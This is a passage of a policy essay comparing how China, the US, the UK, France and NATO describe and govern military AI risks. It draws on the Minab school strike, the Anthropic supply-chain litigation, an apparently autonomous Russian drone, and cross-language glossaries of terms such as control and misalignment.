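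The case went to two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing it and had no basis under the defense procurement statute for the designation. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was now arguing only that it did not trust the company.

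A month later, on 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

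The majority's concern about unpredictability is hard to reconcile with the January strategy. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, at the hearing in May, Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks apply to every large language model, including those of the suppliers Hegseth kept. In January he had told his staff to accept such imperfections for the sake of speed, yet in this case they counted as a reason to exclude a supplier.

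The ruling has critics outside the company. CCIA, a computer industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. Frazier argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the decision even though Congress had described the threats it meant.

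On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The department may choose another supplier, as even the California court accepted. The open issue is whether a company that refuses a lawful use loses only its own contract, or whether the Pentagon may also stop other contractors from using its products in their defense work.

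## Whether the texts match what the militaries write and do

Sceptics object that governments write defence papers for foreigners and can claim to fear anything. Political scientists call such statements cheap talk, because a speaker can make them as easily when they are false as when they are true. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted that critics could dismiss Beijing's public statements on these grounds, so they read 58 articles from Chinese military and technical journals instead.

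The objection can be tested, at least roughly, against what officers write for one another, reports that ministries collect from their own staff, and incidents from two wars in 2026 that show how armed forces use these systems under pressure.

### What Chinese officers and engineers write

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), another CSET study, provides the most detailed test for China. Bresnick searched China's main database of academic journals for titles and abstracts that combined AI with weapons, deterrence or strategic stability, and found 130 relevant articles from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 59 discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the rest gave no affiliation. The articles are in Chinese and address other specialists, so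 the authors had little reason to write for a foreign audience.

Many of them distrust the technology. They argue that current AI handles only narrow tasks with clear boundaries and cannot tell combatants from non-combatants. They describe models as black boxes whose recommendations commanders will hesitate to follow, and at least one article warns against using such models in nuclear command or early warning. Some fear that people will lose control of AI systems, others fear that people will rely on them too readily, and both groups think the result could be a wider war.

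Their complaints about data are more specific to China. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy write that the PLA still keeps some of its data on paper, so other units can't use it to train their systems. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Some authors add that even combat footage would be hard to label correctly because of enemy deception.

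Several authors also write that tests of intelligent weapons are expensive and sometimes dangerous, that nobody can test a weapon in every situation it might face, and that China lacks standards for the tests it can run. If engineers had been complaining about missing standards since at least 2022, the call for quality control in the November 2025 white paper probably reflected work that was still unfinished.

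Most of the scholars Bresnick cites expect AI and related technologies to harm strategic stability by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and arms races and making escalation harder to control. Some worry that a military can't know whether an enemy is already inside its networks, and that cyberattacks move too fast for anyone to contain a crisis. According to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*, Bresnick found that many Chinese experts worried about rapid and uncontrollable escalation, possibly including nuclear war.

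Bresnick's sampling method limits what these findings can support. Only 59 of the 130 articles discussed obstacles, so a majority of the 59 is not a majority of Chinese defence experts. Six of the seven pairs of search terms concerned deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability, which favours articles about escalation, although the seventh pair, "weapon" and "artificial intelligence", was the broadest. Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. That is sensible, but it may overstate the doubts, since engineers in any country recommend improvements such as better sensors. Censorship and self-censorship may also have removed the bluntest doubts. The study shows that some people who build and study these systems have serious doubts, but not how common those doubts are or whether any member of the Central Military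 Commission shares them.

Newer evidence covers purchases better than fears. CSET has analysed 2,857 AI-related defence contract notices from 2023 and 2024. These are useful because purchases cost money, but they do not show whether officers will trust the software they receive. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* lists obstacles including dependence on foreign chips, a possible shortage of technical staff and centralised decision-making that may make it hard for officers to use decision-support systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* quotes the analyst Josh Baughman, who found complaints in PLA media that data were scarce and hard to interpret.

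The armed forces' official newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, has also published warnings, so the Party evidently tolerates soldiers reading such concerns. A July 2025 article argued that humanoid robots in combat could kill indiscriminately and called for research into the ethics and law of using them.

Many of these worries would be familiar to an American or British tester, and Bresnick notes that they resemble the Pentagon's concerns about unreliable AI. Some of the resemblance may come from his headings, since he sorts the worries under terms that Western officials also use, such as explainability, reliability and bias. Chinese specialists also read American military publications closely, so they may have borrowed some worries along with the vocabulary. The complaints about paper records and the lack of combat experience are more convincing, because the specialists are unlikely to have copied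 them from the Pentagon.

The journals differ from the white papers mainly in the sources of danger they describe. Like the State Council Information Office, the journal writers worry about American strength, but they also worry that China's own systems will fail, hit friendly forces or start a fight nobody ordered. Few conclude that China should hold back. Most think the United States is ahead, while American officials worry that China is. The journal writers generally want the PLA to develop the technology as its best chance of catching up.

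### Britain's progress reports and its critics

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first statements from the Responsible AI Senior Officers whom JSP 936 requires. Seventeen organisations have appointed one, including the Army, the nuclear weapons maker AWE and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters.

The ministry describes its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Almost a year after the rulebook came out, more than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but many had not. The work of turning policy into practical instructions for particular systems was unfinished. The biggest problem reported in the statements was a shortage of qualified and experienced staff. The senior officers do not fill that gap, because their job is to make sure that procedures exist, not to test or certify systems.

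The ministry also writes that the organisations have a "strong and nuanced understanding" of the risks of AI. That is hard to reconcile with the shortage, since an organisation with too few people who understand AI can't easily judge its own understanding. The published version doesn't give the number of systems the organisations assessed, delayed or rejected. Its summary refers to recommendations, but no section lists them, so the ministry probably has a fuller version that it didn't publish.

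*UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports a response to a freedom of information request, which showed that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify information that AI generates. JSP 936 tells teams to label documents made with AI, and they may well be doing so. But if nobody collects the labels, the ministry cannot find the other affected papers when a model turns out to make a particular kind of mistake. JSP 936 also advises having an expert review output behind an important decision, which is a stronger check than leaving it to the person who used the software.

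Campaigners make broader criticisms. In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), Iain Overton of the charity Action on Armed Violence criticises secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards. In *Autonomous military targeting* (2026), he adds that the ministry does not record civilian harm. This is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because JSP 936 requires users to monitor a system's performance in service, and nobody can measure how often targeting software is wrong in combat without counting the people it wrongly helped to kill.

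Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) reports that ministers gave a new taskforce £100 million to speed up military AI, with exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. It is unclear whether JSP 936 is one of those controls. If it is, Britain has created something close to the Pentagon's waiver board. The ministry has also replaced its AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which it had praised in October 2025 for reviewing draft policy and real cases, with an AI Expert Advisory Group. Drone Wars UK, which opposes military AI altogether, presents the change as a preference for experts over ethics. The new group may still include ethicists, but its name no longer implies that it must.

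Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, accept that Britain will build military AI. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use it. They note that in August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which will let it train models on battlefield data. Chinese specialists would envy that access. The deal should make British systems better at recognising real targets, though Ukrainian data will fit Ukrainian conditions best.

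Britain's largest relevant project is the Digital Targeting Web, a network to link sensors, commanders and weapons. POST, the science office of the UK Parliament, describes a hypothetical example in which human "deciders" at a headquarters confirm a drone attack on a base. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) emphasizes acting faster than adversaries. According to UK Defence Journal, researchers found no agreement within British defence about how much the project changes, and warned that a goal of a set number of targets in a set time can displace human judgment. Drone Wars UK cites a summer headline in the *Financial Times* that the armed forces were considering lethal strikes without human approval. Such strikes would not necessarily breach British policy, which counts limits set beforehand as human control. But a reader who knew only POST's example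 would expect a person to approve each strike, which the policy does not require.

### American safeguards and the school in Minab

In May 2025, before he issued the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to about 46. The office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to Congress. The order covered every kind of weapon, not only AI, but an office of that size can hardly keep up with the strategy's 30-day target for new models.

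On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and most of the dead were children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval facility and had once been part of it. Drone Wars UK writes that a wall had separated the two for at least nine years and that satellite images showed the school's brightly painted walls and sports facilities.

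The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. Most of what outsiders know about AI's role comes from officials involved in the inquiry, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg News. They have first-hand knowledge, but some may prefer to blame software, a supplier or another office.

By their account, the military had classified the site as a target years earlier. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that its use had changed but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military database, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). In the days before the war, staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Some people at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied too heavily on the Maven Smart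 System and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

Reports disagree about what the software did. EconoTimes cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the school site, and Cole and Wilkinson write that an algorithm reportedly identified the target and that human oversight missed the error. Both accounts fit the older classification if a person put the site on the list and Maven later proposed it from there. On that reading, the software passed on an old human mistake rather than mistaking a school for a barracks itself, and the people who would once have caught the mistake thought the software was checking. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. That was his opinion, but the procedure Palantir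 describes also requires a person to approve each target.

The strike therefore exposes a gap in the American rules more than a breach of them, since Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that proposes targets. The governability principle would not have helped, because no system misbehaved in a way that would have led an operator to switch it off. The strike is harder to reconcile with the Pentagon's reliability principle, which commits it to "explicit, well-defined uses" for AI. Some of Central Command's staff apparently used Maven to check intelligence, a use its maker says it never took on. People familiar with the Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that users often understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them.

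AI was probably not the only cause. If properly checking a target against images and databases takes two hours, 1,000 targets need 2,000 hours, or 50 analysts working ten hours a day for four days. A headquarters without enough analysts will skip checks whatever software it uses. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, writes that the inquiry also blamed staffing cuts and a "gutted" civilian-protection office. Erfan publishes a partisan newsletter and is relaying Bloomberg's reporting, but staffing cuts would explain why some officers relied on the software.

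The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime. Investigators use this standard to decide whether a case deserves prosecution, and it is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir has added a feature to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This is an improvement if the feature uses fresh images, which would have shown the football pitch. A second program reading the same database as the first would have found nothing, because the analyst's 2019 note was stored elsewhere. The change also gives officers a new reason to assume the software has checked the intelligence.

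Longer-term evidence does not support the claim that AI makes American strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of military AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which rose after the Pentagon introduced the technology. The rise may have another cause, because the first Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes there in 2017, as the Pentagon was starting Project Maven. The study is more useful for challenging officials' promises of fewer civilian deaths than for proving that AI caused more.

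### NATO and France

NATO's headquarters bought its own version of Maven in 2025, which means its officers could make the same mistake as Central Command's officers. Drone Wars UK cites a CSET estimate that the system could let a small force make 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. At 45 seconds each, thirteen officers would have to approve targets without a break to reach that number. NATO commanders may never want to work at the pace the software makes possible. But the estimate makes it easier to test the alliance's promise of "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Allies could ask how many targets each officer cleared in the last large exercise and how many mistakes the officers caught.

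French conduct is harder to compare with French texts because little of the French procedure is public. If a partly autonomous French drone hit a farmhouse, an outsider could tell that something had gone wrong but not which rule anyone had broken.

### The drones in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. In August, *The New York Times* reported that AI alone had guided the drone that killed them. According to Meduza's summary of the investigation, *NYT* (2026), the newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage.

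The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted radio signals. The investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. Nvidia does not sell these in Russia, but buyers can get them through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). The computer in the drone that killed the three Ukrainians was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see the terrain images it used to navigate. They say its code shows which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise and attack.

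The missing antenna and the radio silence show that nobody could steer or stop the drone after launch, but not that it chose its own target, since a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The terrain images explain how it navigated. Only the code is direct evidence about target selection, and only experts from one side of the war have described the code. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The Ukrainian account is plausible and quite detailed, but outsiders can't yet check its most important part.

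Even on that account, "fully autonomous" overstates what the software did. An operator is thought to have programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where the software picked out something to hit, such as propane tanks. A person had therefore already chosen to attack the station. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that the drone struck a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering fragments over the area, so the people may have died because of a navigation error. If the station had no military use, the gravest decision was the person's choice to attack it.

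Cole and Wilkinson describe the case as reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement, but the five issuers' definitions do not clearly settle whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon. Under the Pentagon's directive, a lawyer could argue either that "the tanks at this station" is a specific group of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous, or that the operator chose only an address and the software chose the target, which would make it autonomous. China's 2018 definition would exclude the drone because the drone recognises particular kinds of object. Under the French committee's approach, it would probably be permitted, since someone set its task and it could not rewrite its own limits.

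Russia is not bound by any of these standards, so the attack doesn't show whether the five keep to theirs. Ukraine, Britain's new partner in training military AI, is testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov disclosed the tests, and nobody has reported deaths from them.

### What the public texts are good evidence of

The sceptics are right to doubt the documents' reassurances but mostly wrong to doubt their admissions of weakness. When the Chinese government wrote in 2019 that its forces lagged behind, and in 2025 that quality control for military AI still needed establishing, its own engineers were telling one another the same things. The British ministry called JSP 936 an "aiming point", which matched what its senior officers reported a year later. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have left those sentences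 out. The reassurances are less accurate. Many Chinese specialists doubt that current systems can meet China's goal of "safe, reliable and controllable", and the British example with human deciders shows more human involvement than British policy requires.

Public texts are also good evidence of how a government will defend itself after an accident. The American rules put responsibility on the people who approve a strike, and Palantir argued similarly after the Minab strike, saying that the software does not decide and that the government owns the data. An outsider who had read the directive and the 2020 principles in January could not have predicted the strike, but could have predicted most of that argument.

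The texts are poor evidence of workload, staffing and unofficial uses of software, all of which apparently mattered in Minab. A reader of the Pentagon's published principles could not have learned from them that an analyst's warning was in an unconnected system, or that a thousand targets were being processed in days.

White papers are least useful for learning what officials privately fear. The November 2025 white paper, read alone, suggests that Chinese officials worry about American missile defence and hardly at all about Chinese software. The journals correct that impression, but their contributors write under censorship and hold no command. Inquiries into failures would be better evidence than either, because investigators can question the people involved and read the logs. The Pentagon has carried out such an inquiry into Minab, and other governments would learn more about American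 military AI from its publication than from another strategy document.

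## Which risk terms the five share

China, the United States, Britain, France and NATO use much of the same vocabulary in their public texts on military AI, partly because their officials read one another's papers. But they sometimes mean different things by the same word, and two governments sometimes have different names for the same worry. Officials need to know where this happens before they try to agree about a danger.

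The table sorts eight terms by their use in defence texts on AI. A term counts as missing if at least one of the five does not use it in those texts, even if that government or alliance uses it in texts on other subjects.

| Term | China | United States | United Kingdom | France | NATO | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | People bear "ultimate responsibility" | Personnel remain responsible | One of the five principles | Can never pass to machines | Clear human responsibility | Same word and meaning |
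| Reliability | Promised, undefined | Works within well-defined uses | Works under intended conditions | No public definition | As in the US, plus robustness | Same word, different meanings |
| Control | Over "all relevant weapons systems" | Ability to monitor and correct a system | May consist of limits set beforehand | No weapon completely outside it | A commander's authority over units | Same word, different meanings |
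| Unintended behaviour | "Unauthorized actions" | "Unintended" behaviour | Behaviour outside acceptable bounds | Control of risks | "Unintended" consequences | Different words for one thing |
| Judgment | Control instead | "Appropriate levels" of it | Involvement instead | Control instead | "Judgment and care" | Missing from some texts |
| Escalation | Only about cyberspace | Not in the 2026 AI strategy | At machine speed | Deliberate, by Russia | Faster threats | Missing from some texts |
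| Misalignment | Only in civilian and expert texts | "Imperfect alignment", undefined | Not in JSP 936 | Weapons that rewrite their rules | Not in the public summaries | Missing from some texts |
| Arms race | Promises to stay out | A race to win | Warns of haste in fielding | Worries about dependence | Wants faster adoption | Missing from some texts |

Of the risk terms, only responsibility means much the same in all five, though the French *responsabilité* also covers legal liability, which English lawyers keep separate. A French admiral who accepts *responsabilité* for an accident may sound as if he is offering compensation.

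Reliability is also a shared term, but its meaning differs. The American, British and NATO texts tie it to conditions defined in advance. The Chinese government does not define it, but Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), from a group of security experts at Tsinghua University in Beijing, does. It describes a reliable system as one that achieves its goals "under various conditions", has some resistance to malicious attacks and has a fallback for severe problems. The British ministry would divide those qualities among reliability, robustness, security and resilience. A Chinese expert who hears an American call a drone reliable may therefore assume that it can withstand jamming, when the American meant only that it passed its tests.

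Half of the terms are missing from at least one set of texts. "Arms race" is one of them, although all four governments have used the term. In January 2022 the leaders of China, the United States, Britain, France and Russia issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races, and China's State Council Information Office credits China with promoting the statement. Similarly, all four governments joined the consensus on "control and judgment" in Geneva in September 2026, but only the United States has made judgment its national standard.

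### Three attempts to fix the words

The AI glossary grew out of unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). These were Track II talks, held by experts instead of diplomats. They began in October 2019, and the participants soon found that they could not tell precisely what the other side thought without shared definitions (Brookings 2025). They agreed on a list of terms, and each team then wrote its own definitions.

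Both teams published their glossaries in August 2024. The Americans quote Pentagon documents where they can, and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) includes a warning that none of the definitions is official. The Chinese version has 26 numbered entries and draws on the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms, a military encyclopaedia and national technical standards. Four of its 14 compilers came from the National University of Defense Technology or were retired senior colonels, so it is closer to the armed forces than the university's name suggests, though it does not represent their official views.

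The two teams met again in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025. They proposed 20 terms about risk, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). A month later, the Americans added nine terms to their glossary, including loss of control, unintentional escalation and strategic stability. They added a tenth, dual-use technology, in January 2026.

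The separate definitions show differences that a joint text would probably have hidden. The Chinese experts note that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term, and take it to mean that people confirm what a weapon is doing at critical points, including just before a strike. The American experts ask for informed, conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. Britain, the only one of the five that has made the phrase national policy, accepts limits set in advance. A boat that picks its own targets inside a fixed area could therefore be under meaningful human control by the British standard but not by the Tsinghua definition.

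"Controllable" also has different meanings across the texts. For the American experts, it includes the ability to understand how a system makes decisions, which nobody can fully do with a large language model. The White House asks only for the ability to monitor and correct a system. The Chinese experts treat controllability as a synonym for human control. They want human judgment built into research, development and use, and people who can suspend or terminate the system. No other Chinese text discussed here comes as close to the American standard of judgment, although the experts treat this judgment as part of control.

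Some entries define terms in ways their headings don't suggest. In the Chinese glossary, "target confirmation" is a task for the AI system, which checks the target's identity and whether the laws of war allow an attack on it. An American officer who read in a Chinese message that a target had been "confirmed" might well assume a person had done it. The American side defines a "catastrophic" risk as one that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a nation's population or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. If the British ministry read the word that way in its rule on halting projects, the rule would apply only to systems that threatened about 14 million people, or destruction on that scale.

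The glossary's known users are mostly the people who wrote it. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper by members of both delegations, Sisson discusses how to rank the possible causes of an "AI-powered military crisis". Tsinghua CISS published a Chinese reply that quotes the phrase. Neither government appears to have adopted any of the definitions. By June 2026 the two institutes had held 14 rounds of talks, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In May 2026, the two countries' leaders agreed to start official talks on AI, in which diplomats could use the definitions.

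The Non-Proliferation Treaty's five nuclear powers, known as the P5, used a different method, requiring consensus on every entry. In 2011 they set up a working group, which China coordinated. They built on a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms that American and Chinese scientists had compiled, according to the US National Academies. The first edition of the P5 glossary, P5 (2015), contains 227 terms in English, Chinese, French and Russian. The group met in Beijing for two days in each of three years. Settling every term there would have meant agreeing on about 38 a day, so the experts must have settled most of them by correspondence, presumably because few were controversial.

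The group met for the second edition three times in Beijing in 2019 and once in London in February 2020. The P5 (2022) count 60 new terms in that edition's English foreword but 60 entries in all in its Chinese foreword. Both can be right if the book prints only the additions, as its opening chapter suggests. The two editions would then cover 287 terms together. Neither edition has legal status or commits anyone to a position.

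The editions cover physics and inspections thoroughly and strategy hardly at all. The chapter on strategic policy had one entry in 2015 (nuclear parity) and three in 2022 (de-targeting, declaratory policy and assurances to states without nuclear weapons). According to The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016), the Chinese scholar Li Bin pointed out that the first edition lacked general terms, including deterrence and arms race, that explain much of the difference between American and Chinese thinking. The second edition's chapter on strategic policy still lacks them.

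Diplomats have praised the nuclear glossary more often than they have shown how they use it. The P5 submitted both editions to treaty review conferences as a step towards transparency. In the foreword to King's College London's *The P5 Process*, the diplomat preparing to chair the next conference described the update as progress. China's State Council Information Office writes that the glossary clears up misunderstandings and helps the five avoid misjudgment, but gives no example.

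NATO has the most practical system of the three, because its officers have to write orders that soldiers from 32 countries can follow. Specialists from the allies define each term by consensus, in English and French, and the alliance keeps thousands of entries in a public database. Allied staffs use these terms in doctrine and orders, but members can still depart from them, as Britain did with its own definition of autonomy in 2017. The agreed definition of "control" predates AI. It refers to a commander's authority over some of the activities of subordinate or other units, and does not cover a person's power over a machine.

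### Safety, security and control in three languages

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so nuclear specialists use *anbao* (安保) for security. In the phrase "safety, security and effectiveness", the 2015 P5 glossary translates "safety" as *anquan* and "security" as *anbao*. Writers on AI have not adopted the distinction. China's AI Safety Governance Framework has *anquan* in its title and covers both accidents and terrorists who use AI to learn about nuclear weapons. The English word "safety" would lead many readers to expect only accidents.

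Official translations vary too. The English version of China's 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons calls for systems that are "secure, reliable, manageable". The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper uses "safe, reliable and controllable", which is also how Tsinghua CISS translates *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控). The Chinese adjectives behind both versions are very probably the same, so an English reader who compared the two papers might wrongly conclude that Beijing had shifted its attention from hackers to accidents and raised its standard from managing weapons to controlling them.

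*Kekong* (可控) means "able to be controlled". A system can be controllable when no one is controlling it, as a parked car is. The white paper also requires weapons to be "under human control", which is stronger, and quoting only the three famous adjectives leaves this out.

*Shikong* (失控) combines "lose" and "control" and is an everyday word for a car skidding off the road. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) finds no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing and proposes one with two dimensions. Either the system fails to work as people intended, or people can no longer supervise it and intervene. The same paper also applies *shikong* to the spread of dangerous weapons knowledge to terrorists through AI. The American experts use "loss of control" only for cases in which people cannot direct or oversee a system, for example because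 it deceives them or copies itself. A drone that strays for ten seconds and then obeys its operator would count as *shikong*, but few Americans would call this a loss of control.

The Chinese term for "misalignment" is narrower than the English one. The Tsinghua paper uses *shipei* (失配), an engineering term for a mismatch between parts, to describe a fault in the goal that developers give a system. It uses *duiqi* (对齐), "lining up", when discussing human values. An American who asks about misalignment in general could therefore get an answer that covers badly specified goals but not models that have learned to hide their goals.

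French has separate words for safety and security, but which word means which depends on the subject. In the P5 glossaries, nuclear safety is *sûreté* and nuclear security is *sécurité*. At sea and in aviation the meanings are reversed. *Sécurité maritime* concerns collisions and sinkings, while *sûreté maritime* concerns pirates and saboteurs. A French report of an *incident de sécurité* involving a drone boat would therefore describe an accident, but an English-speaking officer would probably read it as an attack or a hack.

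*Contrôle* is harder because in French it often means checking. The 2015 P5 glossary uses *contrôle d'une explosion nucléaire* for monitoring a nuclear explosion, which an English speaker might misread as controlling one. The French term for arms control also varied. The 2015 foreword used *contrôle* while the chapter heading used *maîtrise* (mastery), and by 2022 the foreword used *maîtrise* too. "Human control" normally becomes *contrôle humain*, which a lenient reader could take to mean that a person inspects the weapon or reviews its results. *Maîtrise* would be closer to what most campaigners mean by control.

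Even a text that five governments approved by consensus can differ between languages. The P5's English entry on stockpile stewardship describes a scientific programme that keeps a country's warheads safe and effective without test explosions, while the French heading calls it an American programme.

### One warning shot, five reports

Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat mistakes a fishing vessel for a hostile fast craft and fires a warning shot. The shot hits nobody but lands 200 metres from another navy's frigate, which is passing behind the fishing vessel. No person ordered the shot, and the navy that owns the boat wants to explain the mistake within minutes. The reports below are invented, but each follows the wording of the sender's public texts.

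| Sender | Report | What the frigate's navy could misread |
|---|---|---|
| China | An unmanned vessel took an unauthorized action, and all relevant systems are under human control. | An officer disobeyed orders, or a person was controlling the boat when it fired |
| United States | A failure in an unmanned vessel caused an unintended engagement, and operators have disengaged the system. | The boat was in a fight, or it has left the area |
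| United Kingdom | An uncrewed vessel under meaningful human control behaved outside acceptable bounds, and we have withdrawn it pending review. | A person chose to fire |
| France | A naval drone fired in error within the limits its commander had set, and it is now undergoing a *contrôle*. | The commander approved warning shots at frigates, or the navy is still trying to regain control |
| NATO | An allied vessel showed unintended behaviour, and the responsible nation is taking steps such as deactivation. | The gun is already off; the report also leaves out whom to call |

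The American report is distorted most in Chinese. "Engagement" is usually translated as *jiaozhan* (交战), as in the phrase for rules of engagement, but *jiaozhan* by itself means that two sides are fighting. Beijing might therefore read an American report of a single stray shot as a report of an unplanned battle. American lawyers could also object that the term refers to hitting the wrong target, whereas a warning shot is supposed to miss.

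The British report is probably the most dangerous, because its most reassuring phrase is misleading. Staff in London would use it to mean that someone had set the boat's patrol area and rules beforehand, but the frigate's captain could reasonably conclude that a British sailor had decided to fire near his ship, which would make the shot a deliberate threat.

A Chinese duty officer on the telephone would probably use simpler words than the white paper and say that the boat was *shikong*. The interpreter then has to choose between the past tense, "went out of control", which suggests that the danger is over, and the present, "is out of control", which could lead the frigate to sink the boat.

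The two sides might also disagree about whether the shot was an escalation. By the American experts' definition, an escalation crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant, and it is unintentional if the state that acted did not mean or expect to cross it. So if the frigate's government considers any shot near a warship to cross such a threshold, the incident was an escalation, even if the boat's navy logged it as a software fault.

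In the second Tsinghua paper, the legal scholar Li Qiang suggests borrowing two tests of control that international lawyers apply to armed groups. A state has "overall control" of a group if it equips or supports the group and also helps plan its operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. The navy had overall control of the boat but not effective control, because it did not order the shot. The distinction helps describe what happened, but it would be a poor excuse, since a state is responsible for the conduct of its own armed forces in either case.

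A better message would avoid all eight terms. It would give the time and place of the shot, state that no person ordered it, and report that the navy had switched off the guns on every boat of that type. A captain could act on that at once. The contested words matter later, when officials discuss why the boat fired and how to prevent another shot.

### Do vague words help?

Diplomats often defend vague wording because it gets signatures. Xi and Biden could make their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons because neither had to define "decision" or "control". The Geneva group could put "control" and "judgment" in one phrase in 2026 because each government could read its own policy into it. The negotiators might not have reached any agreement if they had insisted on definitions first. Governments can also quote an agreed word when they ask another government what it meant by it.

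The counterargument is that the signatures may mean little. A policy brief from Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, argues that three nuclear powers define strategic stability differently. It warns that in talks without a shared vocabulary, each government could profess an interest in stability while quietly seeking an advantage. The AI texts support this concern. The American experts say strategic stability exists when neither side has a rational incentive to use military force first. By that definition, a missile shield that made an attack on the United States hopeless could improve stability, but the Chinese white paper lists missile defence among the threats to it. Both governments could therefore sign a promise that AI will serve strategic stability and then build the systems the other fears.

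"Arms race" has the same weakness. The Diplomat's account of Li's views describes a feedback loop in which each side builds up its arsenal in response to the other. By that description, China's own modernisation would probably count as part of an arms race, despite its promise to stay out of one.

Whether a vague term helps or harms depends mainly on how soon someone must act on it. Negotiators who sign a statement of principle have months to find out what the other side meant, so a vague phrase can keep them talking. A ship's captain who has just seen a shell land nearby has minutes, and an ambiguous phrase could be worse than no message. The terms the five share come from documents of principle, so they suit negotiators better.

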